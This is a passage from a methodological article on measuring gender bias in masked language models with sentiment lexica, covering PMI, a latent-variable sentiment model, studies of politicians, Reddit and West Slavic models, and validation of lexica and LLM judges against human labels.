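PMI is also unreliable for rare combinations. The word with the highest value for the non-binary group was *smaller*, at 5.8. The group has only 66 of the roughly 251,000 politicians, so a word gets that score if a model attaches it to one person in the group and ten politicians outside it. Stańczak and colleagues found no pattern in this group's words.

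### Adding sentiment

PMI shows which words go with a gender, but not whether those words are favourable. To study both together, the researchers adapted a model from Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, by the same group that made SentiVAE. In its simplest form, each word has a background value m, which reflects how common it is overall, and a deviation η for each gender:

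p(w | g) = exp(m_w + η_w,g) / Z_g

Z_g is the sum of exp(m + η) over all words, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the background alone gives the word's overall share, then p(w) = exp(m_w). Dividing p(w | g) by p(w) and taking the logarithm gives

PMI(w, g) = η_w,g - ln Z_g

Since ln Z_g is the same for every word, ranking words by their deviations gives the same order as ranking them by PMI.

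The full model adds a hidden variable s, which can be positive, negative or neutral. It treats each observation as three random draws: a gender, then a sentiment that depends on the gender, then a word that depends on both.

p(w, g, s) = p(g) × p(s | g) × p(w | s, g)

The data contain words and genders but no sentiments, so the fitting procedure sums the probability over the three possible values of s. This produces a separate deviation for each combination of word, sentiment and gender. A researcher can then list, for example, the positive words most typical of women.

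Nothing in the data makes the hidden classes correspond to sentiment. They could equally well end up as words for nationality, words for appearance and everything else. The lexicon prevents this through a penalty. For each word, let q(s | w) be the positive, negative and neutral shares in the merged lexicon, and let p(s | w) be the shares that the model implies. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

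sum over s of q(s | w) × ln( q(s | w) / p(s | w) )

Suppose the lexicon gives *brave* shares of 0.7 positive, 0.1 negative and 0.2 neutral. If the model assigns a third to each class, the penalty is 0.30. If it assigns 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25, the penalty is below 0.01. The penalty therefore moves the model's shares towards the lexicon's during fitting, unless the data provide strong evidence for different shares.

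A second penalty pushes deviations to zero unless the data support them, which reduces the problem with rare words. The researchers tried eight weights for the lexicon penalty, from 0.00001 to 100, and five for the second penalty, and averaged the results over all 40 combinations. The average therefore includes runs in which the lexicon had almost no influence. In the published paper, α and β are swapped between the formula and the settings, but the preprint uses them consistently.

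The lexicon penalty applies to a word's uses for men and women combined, so the model can still treat *ambitious* as more positive for one gender and more negative for the other, as long as the total stays near the lexicon's shares. This could be useful, since people use words that way, but a researcher can't easily tell such a pattern from noise.

### What the same method found in books

Hoyle and colleagues' study of books is a useful comparison because people wrote the text. They used 3.5 million digitised books in which a parser had already linked nouns to their adjectives and verbs. They kept the words attached to nouns such as *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, which gave about 37 million noun-adjective pairs.

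The positive adjectives most typical of women included *pretty*, *fair*, *beautiful* and *chaste*. For men they included *faithful*, *responsible*, *brave* and *rational*. To test this apparent difference, the researchers sorted adjectives into 13 categories of meaning, such as body, feeling, mind and behaviour, and compared the 200 most typical adjectives for each gender and sentiment. Adjectives for women were significantly more often about the body and emotions than those for men.

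They also compared the model's output with people's judgements. The correlation was 0.59 for 63 adjectives that earlier raters had marked as stereotypically male or female, and 0.33 for a larger set of 300. Some of the disagreement comes from words like *effeminate*, which people consider feminine but the books use only to describe men.

For overall sentiment, they used a simpler procedure without the hidden variable. They took the 200 words with the largest deviations for each gender and looked up how positive, negative and neutral those words are in the merged lexicon. They found no significant difference between men and women in how positive or negative the words were, but adjectives for men were significantly more often neutral. If they had computed only average sentiment, they would have missed nearly everything else they found.

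### Results by language

Stańczak and colleagues followed the book study's approach almost exactly but took 100 adjectives per gender. Their sentiment figures therefore describe only the words most distinctive of each gender. Most of the words the models produce for men and women may be the same.

To separate the effects of language, model type and model size, they used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which estimates how much each factor adds to a result. Their table gives a starting value for a baseline case, multilingual BERT in Arabic, and an amount to add for each other language or model. For example, the negative share of men's adjectives starts at 0.310 and English adds 0.091, for a total of 0.401. The same calculation for every language gives these shares for multilingual BERT:

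| Language | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.310 | 0.327 | 0.401 | 0.347 |
| Chinese | 0.279 | 0.271 | 0.464 | 0.453 |
| English | 0.401 | 0.302 | 0.185 | 0.247 |
| French | 0.334 | 0.389 | 0.324 | 0.312 |
| Hindi | 0.299 | 0.346 | 0.321 | 0.303 |
| Russian | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.245 | 0.278 |
| Spanish | 0.279 | 0.294 | 0.482 | 0.413 |

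In English, about ten more adjectives in a hundred are negative for men than for women. In French and Hindi, about five more in a hundred are negative for women than for men. In Arabic and Spanish, the main difference is that men get more positive words. In Russian, women get slightly more positive and negative words, and in Chinese there is almost no difference. These figures mostly fit the researchers' summary that English favours women while Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish favour men.

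The paper says that for English and French, the words were often more negative for male politicians, but for French the table implies the opposite, with a negative share of 0.334 for men and 0.389 for women. The claim may come from a misreading of the effects for men. English and French are the only two languages that raise the negative share for men, but those effects are relative to men in Arabic, not to women.

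The French row also misprints the effect on the positive share for women as -0.350. Added to the starting value of 0.347, that would give an impossible share of -0.003. The three shares add up to 1, so the effects on them must add up to zero. The other two effects in the row are +0.062 and -0.026, so the correct value is about -0.035. The preprint has the same error in a table that otherwise gives four decimal places, so someone probably dropped a zero from -0.0350.

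Bold figures in the table mark languages that differ significantly from Arabic, or models that differ significantly from multilingual BERT, not differences between men and women. The researchers compared the genders separately for each model and language. With six models, seven languages and both positive and negative sentiment, that makes about 84 tests, of which about four would look significant by chance at the 5% threshold in the published version. The preprint gives a stricter threshold of 0.05 divided by 3.

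Each comparison of sentiment uses about 100 words per gender, so the result can change if a few words enter or leave the list or change class in the lexicon. Having 250,000 politicians makes the ranking of words more stable, but the comparisons are less precise than one might expect from a sample that large. The English analysis also uses a different lexicon and fewer words per name, so differences between languages can't simply be read as differences in attitude.

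The gender gap also varies with the model. For XLM-RoBERTa, the estimated negative share is lower by 0.057 for men but by only 0.014 for women. In Chinese, that turns a slight disadvantage for men into a disadvantage for women, with negative shares of 0.222 for men and 0.257 for women. The English-only models vary even more. The smallest version of ALBERT has negative shares of 0.390 for men and 0.284 for women, while the base version of RoBERTa has almost no gap, with 0.298 for men and 0.285 for women.

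The researchers conclude that larger models are not significantly more biased than smaller ones, which is a fair summary of the multilingual models. In English, however, the largest version of ALBERT has negative shares of 0.494 for men and 0.296 for women, a gap nearly twice that of the smallest version. There is no steady trend, since the gap narrows from base to large models. Only ALBERT came in the two largest sizes, so it is hard to generalise from them.

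### When the top 100 is the whole vocabulary

A list of 100 distinctive adjectives makes sense only if the model produced far more than 100. The version of multilingual BERT counted earlier produced fewer than 100 in Chinese (53, for men and women alike) and in Hindi (85). The version that ignores capital letters also produced 53 in Chinese but only 30 in Hindi, probably because it strips accents and, with them, many Hindi vowel signs.

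When the vocabulary has only 53 adjectives, the "top 100" lists for men and women must each contain all of them. If both genders have the same 53 words, as the identical counts suggest, the two lists have the same average sentiment, whatever the model associates with men and women. The averages could differ only if the researchers weighted the words by how often the model chose them. This is an inference from the vocabulary counts, and Stańczak and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

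The problem is weaker with slightly larger vocabularies. The large version of XLM produced 149 adjectives in Chinese, 147 in Russian and 130 in Hindi. Two lists of 100 drawn from the same 130 words must share at least 70, and two drawn from the same 147 must share at least 53.

The researchers found no significant patterns for Chinese, perhaps partly because two of the six models could hardly have shown any. It would be better to compare a fixed fraction of each vocabulary, such as the most distinctive tenth, and to leave out any model that produces fewer than a few hundred adjectives in a language.

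### Do famous politicians get different words?

Stańczak reports three further checks on the multilingual results. One used only the 10,000 politicians who appear most often in each language's Wikipedia, another used only politicians from countries where the language is official, and a third compared politicians born before and after the start of 1946. The share of negative words changed little in each check, except that English models produced a somewhat higher share for politicians from English-speaking countries.

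These checks are reassuring about the choice of politicians, but if famous and obscure politicians get equally negative words, the models may be reacting mostly to the names and not to the people. The study didn't include invented names, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The distinction may not matter much for the study's main question, because a model that describes women differently based on a first name is still biased, but it does matter for the claim that the study measures attitudes to politicians.

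### Reading the word lists

The lists of typical words are the best guide to what the sentiment figures mean. These are some of the ten adjectives with the largest deviations in each class for the English-only models:

| Class | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | *divorced*, *fragile*, *women*, *couple*, *next*, *naughty* | *stolen*, *american*, *first*, *fascist*, *great*, *out* |
| Neutral | *bella*, *misty*, *maternal*, *agriculture*, *blonde* | *based*, *archeological*, *hilly*, *retail*, *bottled* |
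| Positive | *beautiful*, *lovely*, *sweet*, *pregnant*, *translucent*, *educated* | *bold*, *vital*, *renowned*, *modest*, *independent* |

Some of these words are in surprising classes. *Pregnant* and *translucent* count as positive for women, and *great* and *first* count as negative for men, though the last two are more likely to be compliments than criticisms when describing a politician. Errors like these may partly explain why men's adjectives in English look more negative than women's.

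Several words also appear in more than one class. *Pregnant* is both neutral (3.0) and positive (3.1), and *divorced*, *bella*, *women* and *couple* are both negative and neutral. Presumably the lexicon has little information about these words, so their strong association with women gives them large deviations in several classes. To avoid this, one could list each word only in the class where it has the largest share in the lexicon, and drop words with no clear class.

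Other words suggest the models weren't describing people. *Hilly*, *archeological* and *bottled* would suit a place or a product better than a politician. The input was only a blank and a name, and many surnames are also place names. *Misty* and *Stormy*, like *Bella*, may be first names. *Stormy* is among the adjectives with the largest difference in PMI between women and men.

The labels above are from the published version. The preprint swaps the positive and neutral columns in its English and Spanish lists. For example, its Spanish list for men has *enterrado* ("buried") as positive and *excelente* as neutral. Anyone who cites the preprint's lists would conclude that models describe men in blander terms than they do. The labels in the ANOVA table are the same in both versions, so the mistake seems to affect only the word lists.

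The Spanish lists have similar problems to the English ones. The negative words for women include *fundadora* ("founder") and *magnético* ("magnetic"), and the neutral ones include *acusado* ("accused"). *Paciente* ("patient") and *mejor* ("better") are among the top positive words for both genders. The paper gives *serious* as a typical negative word for men in French and Hindi. But calling a politician *serious* is often praise, and the word appears beside *knowledgeable* in the PMI results.

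### Praise that carries a stereotype

Even when the lexicon scores every word correctly, a higher average doesn't mean fairer treatment. *Beautiful*, *lovely*, *sweet* and *dear* raise the positive share for women, but the men's positive words, *bold*, *independent* and *renowned*, are closer to what a voter might want in a minister. Stańczak and colleagues think women's apparent advantage in English comes from a few strongly positive words, such as *beloved* and *marry*. The table above supports this. Women's positive share in English is only about six percentage points higher, so a handful of such words could produce the gap.

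In the multilingual models, too, positive words for women are mostly about appearance, while those for men include *successful* in Arabic and *rich* in Arabic and Russian. The researchers also sorted the English adjectives by meaning, as in the study of books. Men more often got negative words about emotions, such as *angry*, and positive words about the mind, such as *intelligent*. Averaging these into one figure hides the pattern.

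*Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* (Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2022) found much the same in what people write about politicians. The study collected about 10 million comments from 24 Reddit forums between July 2018 and December 2019, and used the NRC list to score those that mentioned a single politician. Average valence was 0.325 for comments about men and 0.314 for comments about women. With more than eight million comments, that difference is statistically significant, but it is only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Dominance differed slightly more (0.300 against 0.285), though the gap is also negligible.

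They then used a parser to collect the words attached to each politician and calculated PMI. At first, *Somalian* and *Cherokee* were among the words most typical of women because of Ilhan Omar, a member of Congress born in Somalia, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom critics attacked for claiming Cherokee ancestry. Marjanovic and colleagues solved this by counting how many politicians a word was used for rather than how many times people used it. The most typical words for women became *chairwoman*, *pantsuit* and *matriarch*. For men they included *bloke*, *prince* and *lawful*, and their PMI values were again close to zero.

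Two annotators then sorted the 100 most typical words for each gender by hand. They had to, because the three lexica that the researchers had planned to use covered only 32.5% of the words. The results, as a percentage of each list, were:

| Type of word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 19 | 3 |
| Clothing | 7 | 0 |
| Family | 6 | 0 |
| Profession or political belief | 7 | 20 |

The annotators also labelled each word as positive, negative or neutral, and negative words were not significantly more common for either gender. So commenters can describe two politicians in equally pleasant words while discussing the work of one and the clothes of the other. Commenters also named men and women differently, which no sentiment lexicon would detect. They used the surname alone in 70% of cases for men and 22% for women, and the first name alone in 2% of cases for men and 25% for women.

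Sorting words by hand is practical in a study of language models too. With 100 words per gender in seven languages, each model requires 1,400 labels, and many of the words would recur across models. Hand labeling would also reveal mistakes such as scoring *great* as negative.

### Hurtful words that insult nobody

Negative words can mislead in the same way. In *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models*, Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein (2023) tested masked models for Czech, Slovak and Polish with 923 sentence openings about men, women, people in general and non-binary people. Their measure, HONEST, is the share of completions that appear in HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words. If a model completes 100 openings with 20 words each and 140 of the 2,000 words are in HurtLex, the score is 0.07.

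For the openings that the researchers wrote themselves, with 20 completions each, the scores were:

| Model | Men | Women | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | 0.070 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Czech | 0.051 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Polish | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.018 |

On this measure, the Slovak and Czech models look more than twice as hurtful about men as about women, but Martinková and colleagues trace the higher scores for men to words about violence, death and sickness. The Czech model completed "My son is a" with the Czech for *hero*, *police officer*, *gay*, *murderer* and *sick*, and "My daughter is a" with *teacher*, *actress*, *grandmother*, *mother* and *singer*. Words such as *sick* are unpleasant but not insults. Similar words count as negative for male politicians in Spanish, where *muerto* ("dead"), *enfermo* ("ill") and *ciego* ("blind") are all in the top ten. Some of the apparent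 hostility to men in both studies is therefore only a tendency to mention men in connection with death and illness.

According to the abstract of the West Slavic paper, the models for all three languages produce more hurtful completions about men. The paper's figures and conclusion contradict this for Polish. On the five most likely completions per opening, the Polish model scored 0.052 for women and 0.019 for men. One of its completions for "They changed the girl into a" was the Polish word for *whore*, while the boy became a *hero*, a *doctor* or a *soldier*.

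HurtLex is an automatic translation, and a native speaker recognised only 2,231 of about 3,000 Czech entries as Czech words. The researchers also scored the completions with the translated NRC list and found no substantial differences between genders in valence, arousal or dominance.

The Slovak model's lowest score was for non-binary people. Martinková and colleagues suggest that the model gave more weight to the word *person* than to *non-binary*. One of their examples is evidence against this. The model completed "People deserve" with the Slovak for *life*, *respect* and *dignity*, and "Non-binary persons deserve" with *punishment*, *jail*, *criticism*, *death* and *cure*. Most of these words would probably not appear in a list of insults.

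## Checking the scores against human judgement and other instruments

The politicians study counted *great* as a negative word, and readers can tell only because the researchers published their word lists. Checking scores against human judgement finds such errors systematically. It also gives an error rate, which a researcher needs before treating a gap of a few points between men and women as real.

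### Drawing and labelling a sample

The words or passages to check should come from the model's own output in each language, because a lexicon that scores hotel reviews well may do badly on descriptions of ministers. The sample also has to include words that the lexicon lacks, or the check can't show, for example, that half the insults are missing.

If the model produced single words, people can often label all of them. At ten seconds a word, one speaker could label the 1,031 Spanish adjectives, the largest vocabulary in the politicians study, in under three hours. For free text, they need to label a sample instead, for example 400 short passages per language, half about women and half about men.

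The labellers need written rules. *Validating automated content analyses*, a university tutorial, uses the simplest scheme, in which a person enters 1 for a text with negative sentiment and 0 for any other text. Even for this scheme, the rules must define what counts as negative. For example, *dead* is negative if the study measures tone, but not if it measures how favourably a text presents a person. Labellers also need some context for single adjectives, because they may label *serious* differently on its own and in "a serious politician".

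Labellers shouldn't know the lexicon's score, which model wrote the text or whom it describes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people coding political texts were more likely to read a sentence as favouring immigration if they believed it came from a left-wing party. Replacing the politician's name with a placeholder removes most cues about whom the text describes. Mixing in passages from other models and from Wikipedia makes the source harder to guess.

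With a fixed budget, labelling more texts is better than having more people label each text, according to *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (2021). But more than one person needs to label some of the texts so that the researcher can measure how far the labellers agree. Three people could label the same 100 texts and then divide the rest. If they often disagree on the shared texts, no automatic score can match them closely, and the researcher should revise the labelling rules before they label the rest.

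### Recall and false positives

Suppose speakers have labelled 400 Spanish adjectives, 200 attached to women and 200 to men, and the researcher compares their labels with the lexicon's:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that speakers call negative | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Of these, words that the lexicon marks negative | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All other words | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Of these, words that the lexicon marks negative | 15 | 15 | 30 |
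| Share of all words that the lexicon marks negative | 22.5% | 27.5% | 25% |

Recall is the share of truly negative words that the lexicon marks negative, here 70/100, or 0.70. The false-positive rate is the share of other words that it marks negative, here 30/300, or 0.10. The lexicon gets the overall share of negative words right, at 25%, because the 30 negative words it misses and the 30 other words it wrongly marks negative cancel out.

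The comparison between men and women is still wrong. Speakers found the same number of negative words for both, but the lexicon's recall is 0.60 for women and 0.80 for men, so the words for men look five points more negative. The politicians study found gaps of about this size in French and Hindi. A researcher therefore needs both error rates for every group and language compared. If those rates are reliable, they can be used to correct the scores, which is especially useful when comparing languages.

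Estimating error rates reliably takes many labels. With 100 negative words, a recall of 0.70 has a margin of error of about ±0.09, and with 50 words about ±0.13. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 takes more than 300 negative words. The tutorial's sample of 30 texts is enough for learning the procedure, but if ten were negative, the margin would be about ±0.28.

The researcher may also use the labels to adjust the lexicon, for example by moving the cut-off below which a word counts as negative. They then have to measure the error rates on separate labels, because the adjusted lexicon will fit the labels used to adjust it better than new ones.

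### What word matching misses

Some errors come from the method, so correcting scores in the lexicon doesn't remove them. Negation is the best-known case. "She was never charged with corruption" contains two words that most lexica mark as negative. A program can check for *not* or *never* before a listed word. For example, the keyword lexicon that *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (Chen, 2026) applies to interviews counts "not strong" as a sign of decline. But "The court cleared her of corruption" and "She denied the allegations" contain neither word, and profiles of politicians often contain such sentences.

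Irony is a smaller problem in the encyclopaedic answers that chat models usually give. It matters more when the prompt asks for a newspaper column or social media post, which may call a cancelled railway line "another triumph for the transport minister".

A word's sentiment also depends on its sense and subject. *Blueprints and fingerprints* (Pipal, 2024) gives examples from parliamentary speeches. *Danger* is negative in "being in danger", but "saving people from danger" is praise. *Love* is positive in most dictionaries, but in speeches about crime it mostly appears in "loved ones", a phrase speakers use when somebody has died. *Unemployment* counts as negative even when a speaker describes how the government reduced it.

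A text's subject can determine its whole score. In January 2015, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, the British home secretary Theresa May told Parliament how well the police and emergency services had prepared for such attacks. A dictionary scored the passage as clearly negative because of words such as *attacks*, *terrorists* and *casualties*. A chat model's profile of an interior minister will contain the same vocabulary, while a profile of a culture minister will mention festivals and prizes. If women hold some portfolios more often than others, a difference in subject can look like a difference in how favourably the model describes women. Comparing ministers with the same portfolio removes much of this effect.

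Pipal also gives an example where the dictionary is arguably right. In 2018 Dominic Raab, then Brexit secretary, praised the 2016 referendum as a triumph of democracy. The dictionary scored the speech as positive. Pipal's recommended method, which estimates sentiment separately for each topic, scored it as negative because Raab opposed EU membership. The speech has a positive tone but a negative stance towards the EU, so the two scores measure different things.

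Adjectives that a model writes in a blank beside a name have no sentence around them, so negation and irony are not a problem, but ambiguous words such as *serious* still are.

### Accuracy of the merged lexica by language

Stańczak and colleagues tested their merged lexica for six languages on existing collections of labelled texts. They averaged the sentiment of the words in each text and used the result to label it. For comparison, they took the best result reported in the paper that introduced each collection, from a classifier trained on labelled examples. The scores are F-scores out of 100, except for Hindi, where they are the percentage of texts classified correctly:

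| Language | Number of texts | Merged lexicon | Trained classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93,700 | 82.7 | 81.6 | +1.1 |
| Chinese | 30,000 | 78.2 | 87.1 | -8.9 |
| French | 200,000 | 72.8 | 97.4 | -24.6 |
| Hindi | 4,705 | 63.5 | 75.7 | -12.2 |
| Russian | 8,263 | 67.0 | 70.0 | -3.0 |
| Spanish | 1,474 | 54.8 | 50.7 | +4.1 |

The paper concludes that there is "no major performance difference" between the lexica and the classifiers, which is fair for Arabic and Russian. In Spanish the lexicon scored higher than the classifier, but both did badly. In French the claim is wrong. If the F-score is roughly the share of correct labels, the French lexicon mislabels about 27 reviews in 100 and the classifier fewer than three. The lexica needed no labelled texts, so their results in Arabic and Russian are impressive, but the classifiers still score about seven points higher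 on average over the six languages.

The rows aren't comparable because the collections differ in the kind of text and how hard it is to label. A score of 82.7 in Arabic and 54.8 in Spanish doesn't mean that the Arabic lexicon is much better. The table has no English row because the study took its English lexicon from Hoyle and colleagues, who had tested it on reviews and tweets.

A lexicon can score higher on whole texts than on single words, because errors in different words can cancel out. Suppose a lexicon has the right polarity for 60% of words, its errors are independent, and a positive review contains nine positive words from the list. A majority of the nine will be right about 73% of the time. A score of 73 for whole texts, about what the French lexicon achieved, could therefore come from a lexicon that is wrong about four words in ten. Negation, irony and changes of subject make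 whole texts harder in other ways, but these scores are still not a lower bound on how well the lexica do with single words.

Real reviews mix positive and negative words, so the calculation only illustrates the direction of the effect. Still, the scores for whole texts are neither a lower nor an upper bound for adjectives. The vocabulary also differs. A lexicon can be right about *clean*, *noisy* and *friendly* in a hotel review and still misjudge *populist*. Finding out how well the lexica score adjectives for politicians would require speakers to label those adjectives, which the study didn't do.

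### Dictionaries against human coders

Political scientists and communication researchers have tested sentiment dictionaries, as they usually call lexica, on texts closer to descriptions of politicians. Pipal and three co-authors sampled 200 speeches from each of the British, German and Dutch parliaments. Three native speakers per country rated each speech broadly positive, neutral or broadly negative. They rated about half the speeches in each country negative and 15% to 22% positive.

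The table gives the correlation between each dictionary's scores and the average human judgement. The figures in brackets are for a topic model that starts from the same dictionary but lets a word's sentiment vary with the topic:

| Dictionary | Britain | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicoder, made for political news | 0.46 (0.52) | 0.40 (0.45) | 0.26 (0.36) |
| LIWC, made for general use | 0.28 (0.49) | 0.31 (0.37) | 0.33 (0.38) |
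| A dictionary made for parliamentary speech | 0.48 (0.47) | 0.46 (0.48) | none available |

Even the best dictionary, which had a correlation of 0.48, accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in human judgements. Some of the rest is disagreement between the coders, which Pipal expected because speeches are often ambiguous. The Lexicoder dictionary did worst in Dutch, where it was a machine translation from English. It also did worse in German than in English, so a comparison of the three parliaments would partly reflect the quality of the translations. The topic model helped most where the dictionary was weak, and hardly at all where a dictionary for parliamentary speech already existed.

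*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compared dictionaries, trained classifiers, crowd workers and trained coders on Dutch economic headlines, which ought to be easier to score than parliamentary speech because most people agree on whether growth or a bankruptcy is good news. People did best, the classifiers came next, and none of the dictionaries was accurate enough to recommend. *What's the Tone?* compared five ready-made tools and two tailor-made dictionaries with human coding of economic news. The ready-made tools agreed little with one another, and the tools matched the human coding no better on headlines than on full articles. Combining the individual dictionaries worked about as well as the better alternatives, which supports merging lexica but doesn't show that a merged lexicon is accurate.

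When dictionaries disagree, a researcher's results can depend on which one they choose. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) calculated 37 sentiment scores for a large collection of news and related each to the approval ratings of US presidents. The relationship was statistically significant with some scores and not with others. Chan and colleagues advise against testing one hypothesis with several dictionaries, and against assuming that a published dictionary is valid for a new kind of text. For a study of language models, this means choosing the lexicon by its agreement with the labelled sample, before looking at any difference between men and women. Rerunning the analysis with other lexica afterwards is still useful if the researcher reports every result.

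### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is a model that scores text written by another model. In *From dictionaries to LLMs*, Klähn, Borst-Graetz and Burghardt (2025) compared this approach with dictionaries on 11 collections of German text, from plays by the eighteenth-century writer Lessing to reviews of phone apps. They tested five dictionaries, several trained classifiers and a range of language models. Llama-3.1-70B did best overall, averaging about 97% of the best published score for each collection without training on the task. Models about a tenth of its size came close. The dictionaries did much worse, and Klähn and colleagues consider them no longer competitive.

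Some results were weaker than the average suggests. On social media posts about the German railway, Llama reached 63.7, while a classifier trained for that collection had reached 85.1. Gemma 2, a small model trained mainly on English, usually failed to return a valid label for a German text, although a version with extra training in German did well. The models in the study date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist, but a researcher working in Hausa or Javanese should still check that a judge can read the language. Dictionaries still have the advantage of running in seconds on a laptop and giving the same answer every time.

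The most detailed check of judges on model output comes from Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *REGARD*. They asked 19 models in Russian about 500 subjects, including people, organisations and events, from 12 post-Soviet countries. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6-35B, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for valence, arousal and dominance, using a fixed prompt that defined the scales. For valence, 0 is strongly condemning, 0.5 is neutral or clearly mixed, and 1 is admiring. Despite its title, the study doesn't measure regard in Sheng and colleagues' sense.

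Fifteen people then rated 300 of the answers on the same three dimensions, with three ratings for each answer. They knew neither which model had written an answer nor how the judges had scored it. The table compares the average of the two judges with the average of the three people. It also gives Krippendorff's alpha for the people's agreement with one another:

| Dimension | Judges with people (r) | Judge with judge (r) | Agreement among people (alpha) | Approximate limit on r |
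|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Arousal | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Dominance | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.66 |

The last column estimates how high the first could go, given that people disagree. If alpha is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of three as 3 × alpha / (1 + 2 × alpha). For valence that is 1.58/2.05, or 0.77. A perfect judge's correlation with the average could be at most the square root of the average's reliability, which is 0.88 for valence. The judges come close to this limit for valence. For arousal and dominance they reach about three quarters of the limit, so disagreement among people explains only part of the lower figures.

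A high correlation means that the judges ranked the answers much as people did, but their scores can still differ from people's. For valence, the judges differed from the human average by 0.167 per answer, which is more than the gap between the most and least positive of the 19 models (0.61 to 0.76). These differences matter less if they are random, because they average out over 500 subjects, or if they push every model's score the same way, but they matter a good deal if the judges score one model's style more generously than another's, as may happen when a judge gives evasive answers low arousal scores.

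Some of the judges' errors resemble those of a lexicon. The judges scored an answer about the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh at 0.50 for arousal, while people scored it at 0.25. Chetvergov and colleagues attribute the difference to phrases about an enormous contribution and new horizons. The judges gave diplomatic language about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan a valence of 0.90, and people gave it 0.43. An answer about the 1992 elections in Tajikistan described a crisis, and the judges gave it a dominance of 0.10. People gave it 0.80 because they saw a forcible seizure of power.

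The design has two weaknesses that a later study could easily avoid. Although no model judged its own answers, Qwen3.6-35B scored answers from four other models in the Qwen family. The human raters and the judges also both saw the subject's name, so part of their agreement on valence could come from shared opinions of well-known people rather than from the wording of the answers. And since Chetvergov and colleagues didn't score the answers with a lexicon, the study can't show how much better the judges are than a lexicon on this material.

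Chen compared a judge with a keyword lexicon, using both on transcripts of 256 interviews with 41 public figures, such as the economist Kenneth Rogoff. The overall shares of negative language found by the two methods were within six percentage points of each other. But for 49% of the speakers, one method found a positive correlation between emphasis and negativity across interviews, and the other found a negative one.

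That figure is close to the rate of one half that noise alone would produce. All but four of the speakers had only four or five interviews, and a correlation based on five points can easily have the wrong sign. The four speakers with at least 16 interviews provide stronger evidence. The two methods' correlations differed by 0.90 for Rogoff, who had 17 interviews, and by 0.82 for the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan, but by only 0.10 for the investor Cathie Wood. Two instruments can agree on an average and still disagree about which texts are negative, and any comparison between groups depends on which texts are rated negative. The labelled sample should therefore test the comparison the study will make, such as the gap between men and women, as well as the overall average.

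### Scorers that react to the name

Classifiers and language models read the whole passage, including the person's name, so any bias towards that person can affect the score. Elbouanani and colleagues measured this by putting each of their real politicians into the same 450 sentences and having seven models rate the sentiment towards the person named, in six languages. Each sentence, such as one about someone of limited means who helped to solve a conflict, should get the same rating whoever is named.

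The study used entropy to measure how much a model's answers vary across names. Entropy is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels become more evenly mixed. If a model calls a sentence positive for 90% of names and neutral for the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. With a third of the names in each class, it is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three classes. The model's inconsistency is its average entropy over all 450 sentences.

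In every language, every model's labels were inconsistent when the politician's name in a sentence changed. Sentences tended to get more positive labels with the names of left-wing and centrist politicians, and more negative ones with names from the far right. Larger models were more accurate on average but showed stronger political differences, so choosing a more accurate model doesn't solve the problem. Invented names largely removed these differences and made the labels slightly more accurate in most cases. A researcher can therefore replace the real name with an invented one before giving a passage to a model judge, though the judge can still identify the politician from other details, such as a mention that she led Germany from 2005 to 2021.

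Plisiecki and colleagues found a similar effect in a Polish classifier they had built. Twenty annotators, most of them graduate students of psychology, had labelled 10,000 political texts, and the classifier's valence scores correlated at 0.87 with theirs on texts not used in training. When the researchers gave it only the names of 24 well-known politicians, the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, although a name on its own expresses no sentiment. Politicians from the party then in government scored lowest, several points below those of most opposition parties.

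Party and gender together explained 66.5% of the variation in scores between the names. This overstates their effect, because the analysis used five variables for only 22 politicians, and five random variables would explain about 24% on average. Only two of the politicians were women, so the estimate for gender is unreliable. But a test that shuffled the scores between politicians gave a difference this large less than 1% of the time, so party probably matters.

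To find the source of the bias, Plisiecki and colleagues removed the 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians, less than 6% of the total, and trained the classifier again. The variation explained fell to 42.1% and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Much of the bias had therefore come from labelled texts about the politicians. The annotators were not necessarily unfair, since texts about a governing party may really be more negative. The researchers tried to control for this by including the average labelled valence of each politician's texts, and the party differences remained. Whether or not the annotators were fair, the classifier had learned to score a name, which is a fault when it has to score a description.

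### Are lexica more neutral?

Plisiecki and colleagues suggest using lexica, which they call ideologically neutral, even at some loss of accuracy. They argue that people rate the words in a lexicon one at a time, without any context that could bring in their politics. The suggestion is reasonable, but they didn't test a lexicon.

Once a program has removed the names from the text, a lexicon gives the same sentence the same score for every politician, so its inconsistency on Elbouanani and colleagues' measure is zero by construction. No classifier or judge in their study achieved zero.

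The raters' opinions can still affect the scores through the other words. Plisiecki and colleagues doubt that *conservatism* and *progressivism* should have equal valence, even for a centrist. If a lexicon gives *determined* and *progressive* +0.5 each and *conservative* +0.1, "a determined progressive" averages +0.5 and "a determined conservative" +0.3. The difference comes entirely from how the raters felt about the two labels. With raters from another party or country, "a determined conservative" might score higher.

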